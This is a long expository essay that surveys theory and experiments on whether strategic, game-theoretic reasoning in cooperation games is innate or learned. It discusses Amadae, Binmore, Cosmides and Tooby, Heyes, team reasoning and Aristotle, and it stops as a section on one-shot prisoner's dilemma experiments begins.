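# Is game-theoretic reasoning innate or learned? The evidence from experiments on cooperation

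## What game-theoretic reasoning is and what "innate" could mean

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what other people choose. Economists apply it to auctions and bargaining, political scientists to voting and arms control, and biologists to conflict between animals. The mathematician John von Neumann laid its foundations in 1928, and his 1944 book with the economist Oskar Morgenstern brought it to economists. John Nash soon introduced the concept of equilibrium that most applications now use, as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues recount in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994).

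Game-theoretic reasoning means working out what others will probably do, given their incentives and beliefs, and choosing the best response. It seems to be older than game theory itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a soldier at the battle of Delium, an episode Socrates recalls in two of Plato's dialogues. If the soldier's side is going to win, his own contribution hardly matters and he risks his life for nothing. If it is going to lose, the risk is greater and just as pointless. So he should run either way, and so should every comrade who reasons the same way. The entry acknowledges that this reading of Plato is probably anachronistic. Modern readers can easily find the reasoning in the story, but that doesn't show that anyone at Delium used it.

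Scholars disagree about whether people reason like this by nature or have to learn it. Since 1950, researchers have gathered evidence mostly by having people play small games for money. The results are hard to interpret without fixed definitions of "reason like this" and "by nature".

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the best-known of these games in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute (Amadae, *Prisoners of Reason*, 2015). The mathematician Albert Tucker was on leave at Stanford that spring, with an office in the psychology department. According to Kuhn and colleagues, he made up the game's story for a seminar that a psychologist had asked him to give. In the story, police are holding two people for an armed robbery but can't prove they did it. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the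 other gets ten years. If both confess, each gets five years. If neither does, each gets two years for stealing the getaway car.

Laboratory versions replace prison years with money. Staying silent becomes "cooperating" and confessing becomes "defecting". The amounts might be these, in dollars, with your own payoff first:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
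| **You defect** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates, you get $3 by cooperating too and $4 by defecting. If the other player defects, you get nothing by cooperating and $2 by defecting. Defecting pays more in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that pays best whatever the others do. The other player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get $2 each, although they would have received $3 each if both had cooperated. Letting them talk beforehand doesn't help, because a player who believes the other's promise to cooperate still earns a dollar more by defecting.

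This argument doesn't require you to guess what the other player will do. That makes the game a rather poor test of strategic reasoning, since a person who defects may have only compared two pairs of numbers, without considering what the other player was thinking.

### Equilibrium, backward induction and two more games

In many games no strategy is dominant, so a player needs to predict what the others will do. A Nash equilibrium, which applies to these games too, is a set of choices, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from $2 to nothing. Mutual cooperation isn't, because either player can go from $3 to $4 by switching. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided that players can choose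 at random. Matching pennies has an equilibrium only if they can. In this game, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. An opponent can exploit any habit, so in equilibrium both players choose heads or tails at random, with equal probability.

When players move in turn, the standard method is backward induction, which means working out the last move first and reasoning back to the start. If one player in the dilemma chooses first and the other sees that choice, the second mover earns more by defecting whatever the first mover did. The first mover can foresee this, and so defects too, because cooperating would earn nothing and defecting earns $2. The same method applies to a repeated game of known length. In the last of ten rounds, there are no later rounds to affect, so both players defect. Choices in round nine then can't influence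 round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and so on back to round one. If each round brings some chance of another, no round is known to be the last, so backward induction has nowhere to start.

Backward induction raises a puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Cristina Bicchieri. Suppose a player cooperates in round one, which the argument says a rational player would never do. Her partner now knows that she doesn't follow the argument, and he may do better by cooperating for a while than by defecting at once. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed treating such a move as an accidental slip, which preserves the argument. But a player who doubts that her partner reasons backward from the last round has a good reason not to act as if he did, so early cooperation in a game of fixed length doesn't prove that a player is confused.

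Experimenters also use the public goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all members, regardless of what each gave. If four people have $10 each and the pot doubles, a dollar put in becomes two and returns fifty cents to each person, so the giver loses fifty cents while the group gains a dollar. Giving nothing is therefore the dominant strategy for anyone who counts only their own money, even though each person ends with $20 if everyone gives everything and only $10 if nobody gives.

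In the ultimatum game, one person proposes a split of a sum, say $10, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money prefers one cent to nothing, so by backward induction a proposer who expects such a responder offers one cent. Even a completely selfish proposer will offer more if they expect people to refuse insulting offers, so a split that looks generous may be purely self-interested.

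### Reasoning strategically, playing the equilibrium, being selfish

Someone who calls people natural game theorists may mean that people reason strategically, that they behave as the theory predicts (playing equilibrium strategies, whether or not they reason their way to them), or that they are selfish. Researchers often cite experiments that support one of these claims as evidence for another, though one can easily be true without the others.

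Generous people who reason correctly can still end up in a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two saints, Mother Theresa, who wants only to feed the children of Calcutta, and Mother Juanita, who wants only to feed those of Bogota. An aid agency asks each to nominate a city. It gives most if they name the same city, less if each names the other's, and least if each names her own. Whatever the other does, each saint does best for her children by naming her own city, so both do, and the children of both cities lose out.

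Equilibrium play does not require reasoning about other minds. In *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game* (2022), Wang, Ortega and colleagues trained five mice to play matching pennies against a computer. After a tone, the mouse licked a left or a right spout, and it received water if its choice matched the computer's. The computer searched the mouse's record for patterns of up to four previous choices and outcomes, and played against any that it found. After weeks of practice, the mice came close to the best reward rate available. A simple learning rule, together with a tendency to repeat earlier choices, described their play well. After each lick, the chosen spout's value *Q* moves toward the result, becoming *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*), where *r* is 1 for water and 0 for none, and *α* sets the speed of learning. The rule has no term for what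 the opponent believes. The mice had only to avoid detectable habits, because the computer chose at random whenever it found no pattern, and against a random opponent both spouts give the same expected reward. *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* accounts for human equilibrium play in movement games by the same type of learning from reward.

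Nash's 1950 thesis closes with two interpretations of equilibrium, as Kuhn and colleagues point out. In the first, equilibrium is what a rational player would predict. In the second, which he called "mass action", players needn't understand the game as long as they accumulate experience of which choices work better.

A selfish person can also reason badly. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who wants as much money as possible makes a strategic mistake by offering one cent to an easily offended stranger, who rejects it and leaves them both with nothing. Similar mistakes may explain the results of an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, whose figures appear in *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China*. Fifty people played one-shot versions of matching pennies. With equal prizes, they mixed their choices about evenly, as the theory predicts. Goeree and Holt then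 made one player's win on one option more valuable than a win on the other. In equilibrium that player should still mix evenly, since the opponent can exploit anything else. Instead, 96% chose the option with the large prize, and 92% did so in a version where the large prize was on the other option. These players seem to have considered only their own payoffs. The percentages alone can't prove this, though, because choosing the large prize is the best reply if enough opponents fail to anticipate it.

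*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, by Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger, shows that two players' expectations form an equilibrium if both know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know what the other expects them to do. Strangers in a laboratory can't easily know the last of these. A person can therefore reason strategically but miss the equilibrium by guessing wrong about the other player.

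### Money is not utility

Game theory's predictions depend on utility, a number representing how much a player wants an outcome, given everything the player cares about. Experimenters control only money. If a player also cares about fairness or the other player, utility and money can differ enough that the player is in a different game from the one the money payoffs describe.

If each player in the table values a dollar in the other's pocket at fifty cents in her own, mutual cooperation is worth 4.5 to each of them (3 plus half of 3), while defecting against a cooperator is worth only 4. The best reply to a cooperator is now to cooperate. Defecting is still better against a defector, since mutual defection is worth 3 and cooperating alone is worth 2. These players are therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the dollar payoffs still form one. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection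 are both equilibria of their game, and a perfectly strategic player cooperates if she is confident enough that her partner will. Researchers call this pattern "conditional cooperation" and use the term "social preferences" for the underlying concern for others' payoffs or for fairness.

So people who cooperate in games played for money haven't refuted game theory. They may have reasoned correctly about a different game, or they may have misread the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people rarely face a true one-shot dilemma in daily life and often face repeated ones, so they may at first treat the laboratory game as one round of a longer relationship.

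Under this defence, no choice could ever count against the theory, because utility is whatever makes a person's choice come out best. Some economists accept that consequence and treat game theory as mathematics for describing consistent choice. Anyone who takes it as an account of how people think has to either measure separately what players care about or use games in which caring about others makes little difference. Amadae goes further and objects that payoffs attached to outcomes leave no room for motives such as keeping one's word.

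### Four senses of "innate"

"Innate" is, if anything, harder to define than "game-theoretic reasoning." In *Innateness and the sciences*, Mameli and Bateson (2006) collected 26 proposed definitions. Because every trait needs both genes and an environment, some definitions, such as "genetically influenced," cover all traits, while others, such as "genetically determined," cover none. They judged eight of the definitions scientifically useful, but those eight classify some traits differently.

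The disagreement over what "innate" means causes confusion because people shift from one sense to another. In *Reconstructing Human Nature* (2009), the philosopher Griffiths describes experiments in which he, Edouard Machery and Stefan Linquist gave people descriptions of birdsong. The descriptions varied in whether the bird needed to hear the song when young (fixity), whether all males sang alike (uniformity), and whether the song had a function. When each participant rated all eight combinations, the three features accounted for 70% of the variation in how "innate" people judged the song, with function contributing very little. People thus accept either fixity or uniformity as a sign of an inner nature, and Griffiths argues that they then expect the other features to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) discusses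 a later, fairly small survey in which scientists answered much as laypeople did. *People's Intuitions About Innateness* (Berent, Platt and Sandoboe, 2019) reports a separate bias. Across eight experiments, the more closely people associated a trait with thinking, the less innate they judged it to be. People may therefore judge strategic reasoning to be learned simply because they associate it with thinking.

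Griffiths (2001), in *What is Innateness?*, concluded that the concept is "irretrievably confused" and that researchers should use separate, neutral terms. Khalidi (2009), in *Should we eliminate the innate?*, would keep the concept for mental capacities, arguing that experience triggers an innate capacity without supplying its content. Even if Khalidi is right, an experiment on cooperation measures something narrower than innateness, and four narrower senses of the term cover most of what researchers have tested.

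A trait may be innate in the sense that all humans have it. If comparisons between societies find strategic reasoning everywhere, they support the claim that it is innate in this sense, but they can't show that it is unlearned. Practically everyone believes that water is a liquid, as Mameli and Bateson observe, but they learned it from experience with water. Differences in behaviour between societies are also ambiguous, since people who reason identically will choose differently if they expect different things of their neighbours.

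"Innate" could also mean that game-theoretic reasoning appears early and without teaching. Experiments with children address this sense, but they cannot control what the children have already experienced. The animal researchers Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen used to raise songbirds in isolation to see whether they would still sing their species' song. Daniel Lehrman objected that such a test shows only that the factor the experimenter removed was unnecessary, and Tinbergen came to agree. Researchers cannot run even this limited test on children. A five-year-old who outwits an experimenter may have spent years bargaining with siblings, and no one can ethically raise a comparison group without that experience.

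A third claim is that natural selection shaped the capacity for the task. Studies of chimpanzees are relevant to this claim because a capacity they share with humans may come from a common ancestor. The inference is indirect, and a good score in a game is weak evidence for it, as the mice at their water spouts show. A skill favored by selection may also still have to be learned. Ospreys are adapted to snatch fish from the water, but each osprey learns to do it through long practice. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* calls the step from "adaptation" to "not learned" highly unreliable for this kind of reason. Selection also doesn't have to make everyone alike. Griffiths notes that it often preserves several types when a strategy's success depends on what others are doing, so a population that mixes cooperators with defectors could be as much a product of evolution as a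 uniform one.

Twin studies estimate heritability, the share of the differences within one population that is statistically associated with genetic differences. Heritability can't show whether a trait that everyone shares is innate. If people in a population lacked a leg only because of accidents, having two legs would have a heritability of zero, though few traits seem more innate. A trait can also be highly heritable even though every individual learns it. Twin studies of games measure choices, so high heritability for cooperation could reflect inherited differences in generosity, caution or reasoning.

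Studies of economics students, and of players who gain experience over many rounds, measure how much training or practice changes behaviour. They don't directly test any of the four senses of "innate". A trait can develop on a reliable schedule and still be easy to change. Mameli and Bateson point out, for example, that babies begin to smile in their fifth or sixth week, and that social interaction then changes their smiles a great deal.

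## The main positions: a taught way of thinking, an evolved capacity or a cultivated habit

Writers on this question disagree partly because they are explaining different things. The political scientist S. M. Amadae asks where people got the idea that defecting is the rational choice. The economist Ken Binmore asks how behaviour comes to match an equilibrium, and the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby ask how people think when they trade favours. An experiment that provides evidence against one position may have no bearing on the others.

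### Amadae: a way of thinking that people are taught

Amadae argues that game theory is an invention, and that people who study it come to accept fewer reasons for acting. She imagines five people reasoning about the prisoner's dilemma. The commando stays silent because honour and training demand it, whatever the consequences. The team member considers only what is best for the pair, which is for both to stay silent. The Platonic reasoner believes that reason is universal, so two people in the same position must reach the same decision, and stays silent because that is the better decision for both. The assurance seeker is willing to stay silent if the partner does, but confesses for fear that the partner will confess. Homo strategicus confesses because it means less time in prison whatever the partner does.

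According to Amadae, most game theorists endorse only homo strategicus. Yet only the assurance seeker does game-theoretic reasoning, because homo strategicus has a dominant strategy and doesn't need to predict anything.

Amadae's main charge is that students who master the dilemma "learn to limit their horizons" about which actions are legitimate, because the standard lesson leaves out promises, solidarity and charity and counts only the reward at the end. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, whose 1957 textbook was one of the first, told readers to suppose that the players cared only about money, and conceded that some might think this an abuse of the notion of utility. Amadae says later authors were less careful. The philosopher Richmond Campbell described a "high-stakes" dilemma in which a prisoner who confesses while his partner stays silent goes free with $10,000, and the partner dies slowly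 under torture. If both stay silent, each goes free with $1,000. If both confess, both die quickly but painfully. Campbell took it for granted that each prisoner would rank these outcomes by what he himself received. Amadae thinks many readers would rather walk free with $1,000 than collect another $9,000 by having a partner tortured to death. For those readers, this is what game theorists call an assurance game or stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and only doubt about the other person would keep them from cooperating.

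Amadae adds that people who have never studied game theory often cooperate by default. When she teaches the dilemma in Finland, she says, "the students just cooperate". Her comments appear in *The World That Game Theory Built*, a Center for Humane Technology article based on an interview for the podcast Your Undivided Attention. The episode's notes present game theory's logic as something people have learned and can unlearn.

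The remark about students in Finland is a classroom anecdote, without numbers or a comparison group. The students may also have been reasoning strategically. Amadae herself calls Finland a high-trust society, and conditional cooperators who trust their partners have a good strategic reason to cooperate.

The standard objection to Amadae is that game theory describes incentives and doesn't recommend selfishness. Binmore (2007) makes this point in *The Origins of Fair Play*. Assigning payoffs to a player assumes only that she pursues her goals consistently, whatever they are, so someone who would stay silent if her partner did isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, defection follows from the definition of the game. Binmore compares the complaint that this is a tautology to complaining about 2 + 2 = 4.

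In *Can Game Theory Combat Discrimination?*, Amadae traces the quarrel to the 1960s. The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport worried that game theory trained people to act without conscience. Thomas Schelling, an economist who applied the theory to nuclear strategy, answered that it would be foolish to assume other people will act from conscience. Amadae agrees but thinks Schelling missed the point, because warning diplomats not to count on kindness is very different from telling them kindness is irrational.

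Binmore and Amadae could both be right. Game theory can be neutral about goals, as Binmore holds, and still make students more selfish if teachers always state the payoffs in dollars. Researchers have tested for this effect in economics students. Amadae's position implies that untrained people should cooperate a good deal and that studying the theory should make them cooperate less. Even if studying it does have that effect, that wouldn't show that strategic reasoning itself is taught. The students may already have been able to predict one another, and learned in class only that acting on money alone is respectable.

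### Binmore: equilibrium without reasoning

Binmore doesn't think ordinary people reason their way to equilibria either, but he doesn't see this as an objection to game theory. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, quotes a characteristic argument. The mathematician Émile Borel formulated the minimax theorem, von Neumann's central result about games of pure conflict, before von Neumann did, but thought it was probably false. Binmore argues that if Borel couldn't find the reasoning, there is little point in running experiments to see whether volunteers can.

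According to Binmore, people reach equilibrium through evolution and trial and error. Any process that keeps shifting players towards choices with higher payoffs can stop only at a Nash equilibrium. Songbirds, for example, avoid needless fights by singing in early spring to signal claims to territory, and Binmore writes that they "neither know nor care" that this is rational. Nash's "mass action" interpretation contains the same idea, and the behaviour of the mice that learned matching pennies fits it well.

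In *Natural Justice* (2005) Binmore applied this to morality. He relies on the folk theorem, which several game theorists found independently in the 1950s. According to the theorem, if the same people play a game indefinitely, are patient and can observe one another, almost any pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium. The only proviso is that each player must get at least what she could secure if the others set out to punish her. Suppose that two people play the dollar version of the dilemma indefinitely, and that each will defect for ever after a betrayal. A traitor gains a dollar once ($4 instead of $3) and loses a dollar in every later round ($2 instead of $3), so cooperation can sustain itself without kindness or police. But the theorem permits a huge number of equilibria, and a group has to settle on one. Binmore thinks our sense of fairness evolved to do this for small bands of foragers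 who had no leaders to choose for them, and he compares it to the French convention of driving on the right.

In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) puts the share of novices who cooperate in their first laboratory prisoner's dilemma at somewhat more than half. He argues that the experiment reminds them of a familiar situation where people do meet again, and they follow the habit that serves them there. He draws an analogy with Konrad Lorenz's story of an inexperienced young jackdaw that went through all the motions of bathing on a marble-topped table. The bird's behaviour revealed a lot about what is instinctive in bathing, but it did not show that evolution had adapted jackdaws to tables.

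The habit should fade with practice, as long as the game is simple, the money matters and the players have time to learn. Binmore reports, from two surveys of public goods experiments, that about 90 percent of players end up contributing nothing. Experienced players of the ultimatum game still make and demand fair offers, which looks like a counterexample. Binmore answers that any split of the money can be a Nash equilibrium in this game, even though backward induction picks out only the most unequal one.

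Andreozzi works through a small version of the ultimatum game. A proposer can divide four euros evenly or try to keep three, and 90 percent of people follow a fairness norm, so most responders refuse the uneven split. A proposer who offers an even split gets two euros. One who tries to keep three succeeds one time in ten, for an average of 30 cents, so breaking the norm costs €1.70. A responder who refuses an uneven offer gives up one euro, but only one offer in ten is uneven, so following the norm costs her 10 cents on average. Proposers therefore learn to be fair much faster than responders learn to accept unfair offers, and neither needs to reason by backward induction. Once nearly all offers are even, refusing uneven ones costs almost nothing on average, and the norm can last for a long time.

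Critics have pointed to the restart effect. After contributions to a public pot have collapsed, many players start contributing again when the experimenter puts them into new groups. If contributions collapsed because players learned that contributing loses money, they seem to have forgotten this within minutes. Conditional cooperation explains the effect more easily, because players who stopped giving when others did can reasonably hope that new partners will give more. Andreozzi suggests a reply on Binmore's behalf, that a few generous rounds after each restart cost only a few cents, too little for learning to eliminate them. That may be so, but this reply makes the learning account harder to refute.

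The economist Paul Seabright raises a different objection in *The evolution of fairness norms* (2006). He argues that if foragers were purely self-interested and watched each other closely enough to keep everyone in line, intuitions about justice would have given them no advantage, and it is hard to see why they evolved. Binmore responds that such intuitions are older than language, and that before our ancestors could negotiate, they needed some other way to coordinate. He also denies holding that people care only about themselves. Most of us, he says, make small sacrifices for strangers, and a few people occasionally make large ones.

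Binmore therefore expects people's first choices to vary with their society and with how the experimenter describes the game, but he expects experienced players to end up near an equilibrium calculated from the money payoffs. Andreozzi sees him as a forerunner of psychologists who treat cooperation as a quick habit that reflection can override. Adam Bear and David Rand later turned that idea into a formal model.

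### Cosmides and Tooby: reasoning built for exchange

Cosmides and Tooby make the much stronger claim that natural selection equipped humans with mental procedures specifically for reasoning about social exchange, meaning arrangements of the form "I'll give you this if you do that". Cosmides and Tooby (2015) say these procedures fit the structure of exchange as a key fits a lock.

Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Participants are asked which cards they have to turn over to find out whether any of them breaks the rule. The answer is D and 7, because only a card with a D and a number other than 3 breaks the rule. Most people choose D alone, or D and 3, and usually fewer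 than a third get it right.

In experiments published in 1989, Cosmides gave people a rule with the same logical form from an invented culture: if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face. Only married men have tattoos, and only they are allowed to eat cassava, a prized aphrodisiac. Each card now stood for a man, with what he ate on one side and whether he had a tattoo on the other. Most people correctly chose the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. Cosmides then reversed the rule, so that a man with a tattoo must eat cassava. The logically correct choices were now the tattooed man and the man eating something else, but most people still picked the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo. They seemed to be looking for someone who had taken the benefit without meeting the requirement, regardless of the rule's literal wording.

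Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already proposed a less specialised explanation, in which people learn from experience a general scheme for handling permissions of every kind. In 1995, Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto criticised the method itself. They argued that people barely reason about the cards, and instead draw whatever conclusions from the rule come most easily to mind and turn over the cards that those conclusions mention. If so, a suitable story should produce correct answers even if it involves no exchange. One of their stories concerned a machine that was supposed to print an E on the back of every card with a 6 on the front, but had mistakenly printed some As. The man in charge repaired it and announced that cards with a 6 now had an E on the back. More than half of the participants chose the right cards, although nobody in the story could cheat. Sperber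 and Girotto also objected that the two versions of the puzzle are different tasks, because people have to judge whether the rule about letters and numbers is true, but accept the cassava rule and look for offenders, which is easier.

The machine story shows that people can solve the puzzle without a cheater to catch. Cosmides and Tooby could accept that, and they responded by looking for failures that only their theory predicts. *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence* (Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, 2010) reports experiments that kept to rules about what people may do but varied the circumstances. Participants were worse at spotting violations when a violator would gain nothing, when a violation could only be an accident, or when there was little opportunity to cheat. A general scheme for permissions does not predict this. Valerie Stone and colleagues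 had also described a patient with brain damage who did badly on exchange rules but much better on rules about taking precautions against danger.

These results are fairly good evidence that adults reason about cheating in a specialised way. They don't show where the specialisation came from, because every adult has also had decades of practice at trading favours. Spotting a cheater is also simpler than game-theoretic reasoning. It requires knowing what someone has done and what they owe, and a person could be excellent at it without being able to predict a rival's next move. It would still help with conditional cooperation, since a conditional cooperator has to know when to stop cooperating.

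### Why selection could favour generosity to strangers

If people evolved to exchange favours and avoid cheats, their generosity to strangers in one-shot games looks like a mistake. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, including Cosmides and Tooby, explained it in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (2011). People who meet a stranger can't be certain that they will never meet again, so they may cooperate in an encounter that turns out to be the only one, or defect in one that would have been the first of many. The researchers argued that the first mistake is worth risking to avoid the second.

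Suppose that cooperating means giving up 1 point so that your partner gets 3, that a repeated game lasts ten rounds, and that your partner cooperates until you defect and then never again. If the game is repeated, cooperating throughout earns you 3 − 1 = 2 points a round, or 20 in all, while defecting from the start earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so cooperating is better by 17. If the game is played only once, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3, so cooperating is worse by 1. If *p* is the chance that the game is repeated, cooperating is better on average when 17*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/18, so it is the better choice even if you are 90 percent sure that you will never see this person again.

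The team tested the idea by simulating evolution. Each generation had 500 agents, paired at random to play either a single dilemma or a repeated one. Every agent saw a cue that was somewhat higher, on average, in repeated games, and used it to judge as accurately as possible which kind of game it was playing. Agents inherited a probability of cooperating when they believed the game was single. This probability started near zero, and agents who earned more left more offspring.

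Over 10,000 generations, agents evolved to cooperate much more often even when they believed that a game was single. When half the games were single and cooperation gave a benefit of 3 for a cost of 1, that belief had a 16 percent chance of being wrong. Agents who held it evolved to cooperate 87 percent of the time when repeated games averaged five rounds, and 96 percent when they averaged ten. Clearer cues cut the chance of error to 7 percent, not far above the 1 in 18 at which cooperating breaks even with ten rounds, and the agents still cooperated 47 percent of the time when repeated games averaged ten rounds. In other runs, the agents always acted on their beliefs, and what evolved was how much evidence they needed before believing that a game was single. They came to need so much that they cooperated in about 60 percent of single games and defected in only 1 percent of repeated ones.

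Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, compare generosity in a one-time encounter to leaving a tip in a foreign restaurant that you will never visit again. Generosity evolved in their simulation even though it had no competing groups and no reputations. They use this result to argue against theories in which such generosity requires selection between groups.

Luke McNally and Colin Tanner objected that the defectors in the simulation were too stubborn. Once they had chosen to defect, they did so in every round and lost all the later gains from cooperation. A hesitant player might defect first and cooperate later. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, accepted that this would weaken selection for generosity but said that selection would still favor it. The worked example suggests that the weakening could be severe. If your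 partner copies whatever you did in the previous round, you can defect in round one and earn 3, cooperate in round two while your partner retaliates and lose 1, then earn 16 from eight rounds of mutual cooperation. That makes 18, only 2 less than you would have earned by cooperating from the start. Cooperating at once is now better only if the chance of repetition exceeds 1 in 3, so an agent with a 16 percent chance of meeting its partner again would do better to defect first.

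The simulation shows what selection could produce, but not whether it did so in humans. The same arithmetic applies to someone who has learned from experience that strangers tend to turn up again. Both the evolutionary and the learned versions predict generosity in one-shot games, even when the experimenter has told people that they will play only once. The evolutionary version also implies that this generosity should be very widespread and should not depend on a particular upbringing. Neither version requires generous people to calculate anything about their partners, so the model supports an evolved tendency to cooperate rather than evolved game-theoretic reasoning.

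### Heyes: learning to read minds

Predicting what other people will do usually involves some idea of what they believe and want. Psychologists call working this out mind-reading, and many of them think the ability is genetically inherited. Cecilia Heyes, in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), argues that children learn it from the people around them, much as they learn to read print. In her view, children inherit basic traits such as an interest in faces and voices, a tolerant temperament and a powerful general ability to learn, and they acquire mind-reading, imitation and language through culture.

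Her best argument is the comparison with reading. Reading is fast, automatic and dependent on particular brain regions, all of which people take as signs of an evolved faculty. But writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have built a faculty for reading it. If teaching can produce one specialised skill, finding another in adults doesn't show that it evolved genetically. This point applies directly to Cosmides and Tooby's card experiments.

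She and Chris Frith have also drawn on research in Nicaragua, where deaf people began to create a new sign language in the 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that the earliest signers, who had few signs for mental states, did poorly as adults on tests of predicting the actions of someone with a false belief. Younger signers, who had more of these signs, did better. About two years later, the older group had learned more of them and improved on the tests. The groups were small, and the signers may have understood beliefs all along but been unable to show it, although the tests used pictures to minimize the use of language.

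The most serious evidence against Heyes comes from babies. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person searched for a toy in a place she hadn't seen it move to, as if they had expected her to act on her false belief about where it was. Babies of that age can hardly have learned about beliefs through conversation. Heyes replies that they may have been reacting to unfamiliar combinations of objects and movements. Several laboratories have since failed to reproduce similar findings, and the dispute remains open.

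Heyes and Amadae both think that people learn something important to strategic reasoning, but they have very different views of when this happens. For Heyes, the learning starts in infancy and could happen to almost everyone in every society, so finding strategic reasoning all over the world wouldn't count against her view. Her view does imply that children who hear more talk about thoughts and wishes should become strategic earlier, without anyone needing to have heard of the prisoner's dilemma.

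### Bacharach and Sugden: "What should we do?"

In all the positions so far, a strategic person asks, "What should I do, given what the others will do?" The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden argued that people can also ask, "What should *we* do?" and then carry out their own part of the answer. They called this team reasoning, and Amadae's team member reasons this way in her cell. Bacharach's *Beyond Individual Choice*, co-edited by Sugden, was published posthumously in 2006.

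Their favourite illustration is a game called Hi-Lo. Two people separately choose High or Low. If both choose High, each gets $2; if both choose Low, each gets $1; otherwise, neither gets anything. Practically everyone chooses High and thinks it obvious, yet ordinary game theory has trouble explaining why. High is the best reply to High, but Low is also the best reply to Low, so both pairs are equilibria. I should choose High if I expect you to, and you should if you expect me to, but this reasoning gives neither of us a reason to expect it in the first place. Concern for others doesn't explain the choice either, because the players' interests are already identical. Someone who asks what *we* should do sees at once that both should choose High.

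I can also escape the circle in a less radical way. If I have no idea what you will do and treat your choice as a coin toss, High earns me $1 on average and Low only 50 cents, so a single step of reasoning is enough to choose High. Defenders of team reasoning answer that this gets the right result from a false belief, since I don't think you are tossing a coin. They have a point about perfectly rational players, but the simpler explanation may be good enough for ordinary people in a laboratory.

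In the prisoner's dilemma, a team reasoner cooperates if she can count on her partner to reason the same way. Bacharach and Sugden differ over what she does when she can't. Bacharach's team reasoner picks the plan that is best for the team, allowing for the chance that the other person isn't thinking as a member of the team. In the game where defecting against a cooperator pays $4 and leaves the cooperator with nothing, the pair gets $4 in total, the same as from mutual defection. A reasoner who cares only about the total therefore loses nothing by cooperating with a defector, and should cooperate if there is any chance that her partner is doing the same. Sugden's team reasoner does her part only if she has reason to believe that the other will do theirs.

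Amadae reports that some game theorists worry that this approach doesn't specify who gets what once the team has succeeded. The question hardly arises in Hi-Lo or a symmetrical dilemma, but it would in the ultimatum game, where the two players want different splits. A more general difficulty is explaining when people think as a team. Bacharach thought it depended on how they see the situation, and that they are more likely to think in terms of "we" when they notice a shared interest that neither can secure alone. Experimenters can test this by changing a game's description but not its payoffs. A change in cooperation would fit Bacharach's account, but it would also fit Binmore's, in which the new description calls up a different habit. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need to know what players expected of each other and how they arrived at their choices.

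### Aristotle: capacity and practice

Binmore places himself in the naturalistic tradition in ethics and names Aristotle as its founder. In the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that nature makes us able to acquire virtues of character, and that habit completes them. He contrasts these virtues with a stone's fall and with sight, which are both natural. A stone can't be trained to rise, even by throwing it upwards ten thousand times, and we had sight before we ever used it. But we become just by doing just things, in the same way that people become good builders by building well and bad builders by building badly.

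Aristotle noticed that this sounds circular, because it seems that a person must already be just to do just things. He answered that a beginner can do the right thing under someone else's guidance, as a pupil can write a grammatical sentence before understanding grammar. The beginner only later comes to do it knowingly, for its own sake and from a settled character.

Aristotle was writing about justice and courage, so extending his view to strategic reasoning takes some care. He thought that intellectual virtues grew mostly through teaching, and he distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to find effective means to any goal, good or bad. Working out a best reply is a form of cleverness, whereas keeping faith with a partner depends on character. Someone could therefore learn to work out best replies from a textbook and learn to keep faith through years of dealing with neighbours,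 and a change in one ability needn't change the other.

In Binmore's account, practice teaches players which choices earn them more, while their goals stay much the same. Aristotle thought that practice also changes what people enjoy, so that someone with the right upbringing takes pleasure in acting fairly. If he was right, people who grew up under different institutions should differ in how willingly they cooperate, even when they understand the game equally well and expect the same of their partners, and a few rounds in a laboratory shouldn't remove the difference.

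## One prisoner's dilemma with a stranger

Binmore estimates that somewhat more than half of novices cooperate in their first laboratory dilemma. This is about right as an average, but the share varies a lot with the payoffs and with who is playing. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured this share in three experiments with a total of 1,993 people.

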